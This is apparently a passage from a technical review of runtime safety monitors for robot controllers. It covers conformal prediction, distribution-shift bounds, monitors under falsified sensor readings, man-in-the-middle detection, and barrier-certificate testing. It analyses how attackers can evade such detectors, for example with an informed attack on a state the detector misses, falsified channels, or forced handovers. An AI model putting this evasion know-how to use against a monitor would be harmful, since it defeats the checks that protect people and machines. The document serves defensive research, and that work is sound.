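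For UNISafe, Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it is running. This limitation matters especially for attacks, because an attacker can cause such a disturbance by shoving the robot. The networks' predictions of where an action would take the robot may match perfectly, but they don't account for the shove.

### Known failures or unfamiliar states

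A detector trained on failures is the better choice when new failures resemble old ones, because it can ignore a green towel or a moved camera if the change doesn't affect the outcome. It is weak when a new hazard, such as a wall in front of the humanoid, changes what counts as failure.

A novelty detector might fire if its input includes the wall, but it would also fire when the robot was going to walk safely past it.

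Small attacks are difficult for novelty detectors too. After one of Xiong and colleagues' tiny shifts, the humanoid's posture looks almost normal at first, and by the time it looks unusual, the fall may be well under way. A classifier trained on labelled failures at least has a chance to learn which of these nearly normal states lead to a fall.

This makes it sensible to use both kinds of detector, but the designer has to decide how to combine them. UNISafe treats a state as dangerous if either signal flags it, while FIPER requires its two signals to agree. When Römer and colleagues let either FIPER signal trigger an alarm, recall rose to between 93% and 100%, depending on the threshold type, but the false positive rate was between 57% and 95%. That may be acceptable for an arm that can stop and wait for help. The humanoid becomes less safe when its fallback policy takes over too often, so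 it would need much more selective signals or a fallback policy that can walk safely on its own.

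## What can be proved about a detector

The experiments so far measure detectors on attacks that somebody chose to run. A proof can also cover untried attacks, but only under assumptions about them that a real attacker may violate.

### What a test without misses proves

If a detector misses each unsafe case with probability p, it catches n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is about e^−3, or 5%. A higher miss rate makes a run without misses even less likely, so engineers who see no misses in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had never seen, provided n is above 30.

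Zolfagharian and colleagues' detector caught all 99 unsafe Cart-Pole episodes, which shows only that its miss rate is probably below 3%. Catching all of 3,000 independent unsafe cases would show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, but that many cases are hard to collect for a robot that rarely falls. Xiong and colleagues' humanoid fell in 0.38% of its randomly disturbed runs, so collecting 3,000 falls this way would take about 790,000 runs. A guided attack search would produce 3,000 falls in about 150,000 runs, but many of those falls would be too similar to count as independent cases. Several states from the same fall aren't independent either.

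The limit holds only for new cases from the same source as the test cases, and so does Phan and colleagues' certificate of 99.7% accuracy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. It requires the recorded cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent cases from one source are always exchangeable.

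*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a system that warns drivers of danger. A program predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and the score is a weighted distance to the nearest one, so a low score suggests danger. Suppose the engineers have 30 recorded cases that turned out to be unsafe. They set the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, and the system raises an alarm whenever a new score is at or below it. The system then misses a new unsafe case only if that case scores higher than all 30. If all 31 cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score (ignoring ties), so the probability of a miss is 1/31, or about 3.2%.

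This argument holds even if the score is poor. A useless score gives the same miss rate but many more false alarms, because safe and unsafe cases then have similar scores. Having too few unsafe examples also leads to many more false alarms. A target miss rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. Luo and colleagues prove that with only nine examples, any system that works from the order of the scores and guarantees a 5% miss rate must have a false positive rate of at least 50%.

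The 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 examples that the engineers might have collected, and their own set may have produced a bad threshold. If the cases are independent, the chance that this particular detector misses more than 5% of unsafe cases is 0.95^30, or 21%, and the 95% limit on its miss rate is about 10%. The rule of three gives about the same limit for a detector that caught 30 cases out of 30. Conformal prediction therefore needs fewer examples partly because its guarantee, which covers only the average, is weaker.

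The guarantee also covers only one new case at a time. Luo and colleagues point out that misses may be correlated, which matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision but a great deal to a company with a large fleet. In two sets of real driving data, neither of which included attacks, misses were not highly correlated. The miss rates stayed within the guaranteed limit, and many of the systems had a false positive rate below 1%. Most of these experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples.

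Several recent robot detectors, like that of Gu and colleagues, apply the method to successful runs instead, to limit false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold from the scores of whole runs, because consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable. The probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is then at most the chosen rate, if there is no distribution shift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee with the same restriction. Neither guarantee covers missed failures, so a detector that never fired would satisfy both.

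### How far a new attack can raise the error

A new kind of attack breaks exchangeability, because its cases come from a different source. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of a much gentler change, using records of electricity use in Australia. As conditions drifted, prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so far less often over a long period.

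How much worse a detector can get depends on how different the new cases are. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. If P is the distribution of the old cases and Q that of the new ones, then

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A can be any set of cases. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

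Now let E be the set of cases that the detector labels wrongly. If every case keeps its correct label, E stays the same when the attack changes, and

Q(E) = P(E) + [Q(E) − P(E)] ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

The error can therefore rise by at most the distance. A detector that errs on 1% of the old cases could err on up to 31% of new ones at a distance of 0.3. Conformal guarantees weaken in the same way, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for a different application. For the warning system with 30 examples, a distance of 0.3 between old and new unsafe cases would raise the limit from 3.2% to 33.2%.

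The actual rise may be much smaller. Suppose 50% of the humanoid's recorded falls go forward, 30% backward and 20% sideways. The detector misses 5% of the sideways falls and no others, so its overall miss rate is 1%. A new attack causes 20% forward, 30% backward and 50% sideways falls, but falls in each direction look the same as before. The distance is 0.3, but the miss rate rises only to 2.5%. It could reach 31% only if the detector missed all the additional sideways falls. An ordinary change of conditions is unlikely to cause that, but an attacker who searches for misses is trying to.

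An informed attacker can use a single state that the detector misses in every attack. If the old cases were spread over a continuous range of states, that exact state had probability zero among them, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of 101%. The bound therefore puts no limit on the error for attacks like those in the informed-attack experiments.

The assumption about labels matters just as much. A new controller or hazard can change many labels without changing the states, in which case the distance is 0 but the error can rise by any amount.

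Even where the assumption holds, engineers seldom know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without formulas for both distributions. Barber and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the detector's scores on old and new cases, and the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between cases. This helps when an attack mainly changes variables that the detector ignores. If the detector uses a threshold, only the share of scores on each side of it matters. The largest difference in that share between old and new cases, over all thresholds, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) uses it to derive bounds that are generally tighter. Engineers could estimate this distance from labelled examples of the new attack,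 but they could also use those examples to count the detector's misses directly.

Engineers can also limit the distribution shift that a safety controller itself causes. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) study safety controllers that use a learned model of the machine and conformal prediction to bound the model's error. A new controller changes the machine's trajectories, and the bound may not hold on the new ones. They therefore update the controller in rounds and restrict how much each update can increase the model's error, which preserves the guarantee from one round to the next.

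Another option is to raise or lower the threshold during operation according to recent errors. This approach keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change, and *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds on it. To control misses this way, a detector would need feedback on each one, and for the humanoid every miss is a fall. It would also need feedback on which alarms were correct, but once the fallback policy takes over, nobody can observe what the original controller would have done.

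### When attacked and normal data look alike

The same distance limits how well any detector can recognise an attack in the first place. Let P now be the distribution of the detector's input in normal operation, Q its distribution under attack, and A the set of inputs at which the detector fires. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its recall is Q(A), so

recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

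If the distance is 0.1 and the engineers accept 1% false alarms, recall is at most 11%. More training data or a larger network can't raise this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the detector chooses A. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) showed that attacks close to this limit exist.

A longer record of the run can improve detection. If the detector receives ten independent readings, each at a distance of 0.1 from normal, the distance between the complete records can be as large as 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Recall could then be as high as 66% with 1% false alarms per record. However, collecting the readings takes ten steps, and that delay may be too long for the fallback policy to work.

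The proof also holds with safe and unsafe cases in place of normal and attacked ones. In that form, it doesn't limit a detector that receives the full and exact state, as long as the state determines the label. A safe and an unsafe state are then different inputs, however close together they are, so the distance between the two classes is 1. Learning to tell them apart may still be hard, but it isn't impossible. It can become impossible when the sensors omit something important, such as friction, or when the attacker falsifies their readings.

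### Monitors with falsified measurements

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* gives exact conditions under which a monitor can cope with false readings. The machine is a mobile phone network whose state is the load on each cell, and linear equations known to the monitor describe how the load changes. The attacker controls up to q measurement channels, can send any values on them, and can influence the learned controller as well. The first theorem also assumes that:

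- the sensors have no noise and the monitor reacts without delay,
- the fallback policy can recover from any state in which it takes over,
- the monitor may hand over control only after the true state has left a central zone, so it can't buy safety by always raising the alarm,
- the attacker can steer the network into states that the sensors would fail to distinguish.

Under these assumptions, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the readings still determine the state after any 2q channels are removed.

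The factor of two is easiest to see with sensors that all measure the humanoid's height. If there are two sensors, one reading 0.95 and the other 0.70, either could be the false one. A third sensor identifies the false one by agreeing with the other. Tolerating one corrupt sensor therefore requires three in total, so that one remains after any two are removed. In general, the attacker falsifies q channels so that the readings could also be explained by q different channels being false.

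The monitor only has to determine whether the state is safe, so a second theorem requires the readings to determine just the quantities in the safety specification. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if the specification covered every cell, two if it covered a single cell, and three if it covered only the total load. A narrower specification does not always raise the limit, which was also one when the specification covered three alternating cells.

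Trusted sensors can help even more. Six of the eight channels carried data from phones, which an attacker can own, and two came from counters inside the base stations. With a third counter, the trusted readings were enough to determine the state, so the monitor could ignore the phones even if all six of their channels were corrupt at once. To protect the humanoid in the same way, the separate sensors suggested earlier, which the attacker can't reach, have to determine the safety-relevant part of its state, over time if not at every instant.

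If the condition fails, the monitor can still favor safety over availability by computing every state that fits the readings and handing over control if any of them is outside the central zone. In one simulated attack, a monitor that used the attacker's preferred explanation never fired, and the load reached 52.9, when the safe limit was 1. The cautious monitor handed over control at step 13, and the load never exceeded 0.58. This method also works with sensor noise if the noise has a known bound, but more noise causes more unnecessary interventions.

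The attacker can still force a handover at will by pushing the state to the edge of the central zone. In the phone network, forced handovers only reduce performance, but on the humanoid, an attacker could use them to cause falls.

The attack requires an accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model had a random error of 1%, the false readings revealed the attack in 92% of trials. With an error of 0.5%, they revealed it in 76%. The theorems cover only linear systems, and a walking robot is far from linear.

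### An attacker between the controller and the machine

A stronger attacker replaces all the feedback the controller receives and changes the actions it sends. The feedback describes a fictitious machine that behaves normally, while the attacker steers the real one toward failure. No trusted sensor is left, so the controller can only check whether the feedback matches the behavior of the machine it trained on.

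Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the controller's Q-values. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and an attacker who first listens for a while to learn how the machine behaves. The Q-value of an action should equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The detector computes the difference at every step,

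d = Q(s, a) − r − γ·V(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, V(s′) its estimated value and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. It then averages d separately for each combination of state and action.

Let ε be the largest error in the controller's Q-values. Without an attack, every average eventually lies within (1 + γ)·ε of zero. An attacker whose model of the machine is slightly wrong invents next states with the wrong frequencies, which shifts the averages. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their detector is certain to separate the two situations in the long run, whatever policy the controller follows, if and only if

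Φ > 2·(1 + γ)·ε.

With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, for example, normal averages stay within 0.14 of zero, and Φ has to be above 0.28. This means the controller's information about the machine has to be sufficiently better than the attacker's.

This leads to a result about learning time. The attacker's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t observations, so the controller's error has to shrink just as fast. The time the controller needs therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's, multiplied by (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. An attacker who listens twice as long forces the controller to learn for twice as long. The multiplier is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in Rani and Franceschetti's simulation, but about 4 million for γ = 0.99, a common choice in robot control. (These figures leave out a constant factor.)

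Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detector can do better than linear growth. But their proof uses the condition for their own detector, so it is less clear that the result covers every other design.

An attacker who strikes only part of the time is harder to detect, because normal steps dilute the averages. If the attack is active in a tenth of the steps, the controller's error has to be ten times smaller, and reaching that accuracy takes about a hundred times as much learning.

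Rani and Franceschetti simulated a random walk over 11 positions with three actions, running 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was roughly a straight line, as the theorem predicts. But the guarantee holds only as the observation time grows without limit. It doesn't limit how long detection can take, so the attacker may wreck the machine before the averages settle.

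### Testing a safety certificate during operation

A detector's guarantee usually depends on conditions that held during training. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test such a condition while the machine is running, without knowing what kind of attack or fault might break it.

A barrier certificate is a function B that is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set. From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, a run that starts at x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). If B(x₀) = 0.02, for example, the probability of a violation is at most 2%. When B is a neural network trained on examples, the first two conditions are easy to build in, but the condition on the expected value may fail, either from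 the beginning or after the machine changes.

The monitor tests the third condition by placing bets against it. Its evidence M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ·(change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the step. If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the bets make no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that M has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. The monitor can check M after every step without increasing this false alarm rate.

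The largest permitted bet is 1/B, a limit that keeps M from becoming negative. If the monitor always bets this much, M equals the current value of B divided by its starting value, so a rise in B from 0.02 to 0.40 triggers the alarm. But M then shrinks whenever B falls. Cao and colleagues' preferred version bets only when B has recently been rising, which preserves the evidence M has accumulated. On a simulated oscillator with an invalid certificate, this version raised alarms more than 5% of the time from 79% of the starting states, compared with 24% for the version that always makes the largest bet.

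Cao and colleagues then compared three ways of running each system: ignoring the alarm, stopping the run at the alarm, and running again after updating the certificate or the controller with the collected data.

| System | Unsafe, no intervention | Unsafe, stopped at alarm | Unsafe, after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arm with faults | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Oscillator with a certificate invalid from the start | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
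| Oscillator with an added disturbance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows how an alarm here differs from one in Xiong and colleagues' shield. The disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor fired in 47% of the runs, although none became unsafe. These alarms were correct, because the monitor tests the certificate and doesn't predict violations. For the same reason, a machine can move toward danger without triggering an alarm if B behaves as the certificate allows.

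The robot arm experiment comes closest to a test against attacks. The arm's controller, a vision-language-action model, performed three tasks while Cao and colleagues rotated its motion commands by 90 to 180 degrees or pushed the arm's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. This happened in 83 of 180 runs without intervention, in 19 when the arm was stopped at the alarm, and in 1 after the update. The certificates came from runs without these faults, so the monitor recognised disturbances that were absent from its training.

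Many of the remaining 19 were too fast for it. In some runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Cao and colleagues had already lowered the threshold for early alarms, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With a constant threshold, 22.22% of the runs were unsafe despite the stop. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm at either setting, but by the rule of three, 30 runs can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

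The stop, which locks the joints, protected the arm but did not help it complete tasks, because most of the faults made the tasks impossible anyway. The arm completed 5.56% of the tasks with the stop and 6.67% without it.

After the update, the arm completed 56.11% of the tasks. The update estimated how each fault distorted the arm's movements and corrected the commands to compensate, using three additional runs for each task and fault. The test runs had different starting positions but the same faults, so this result measures how well the arm copes with a disturbance it already has data on. Cao and colleagues don't report using the correction for one fault against another.
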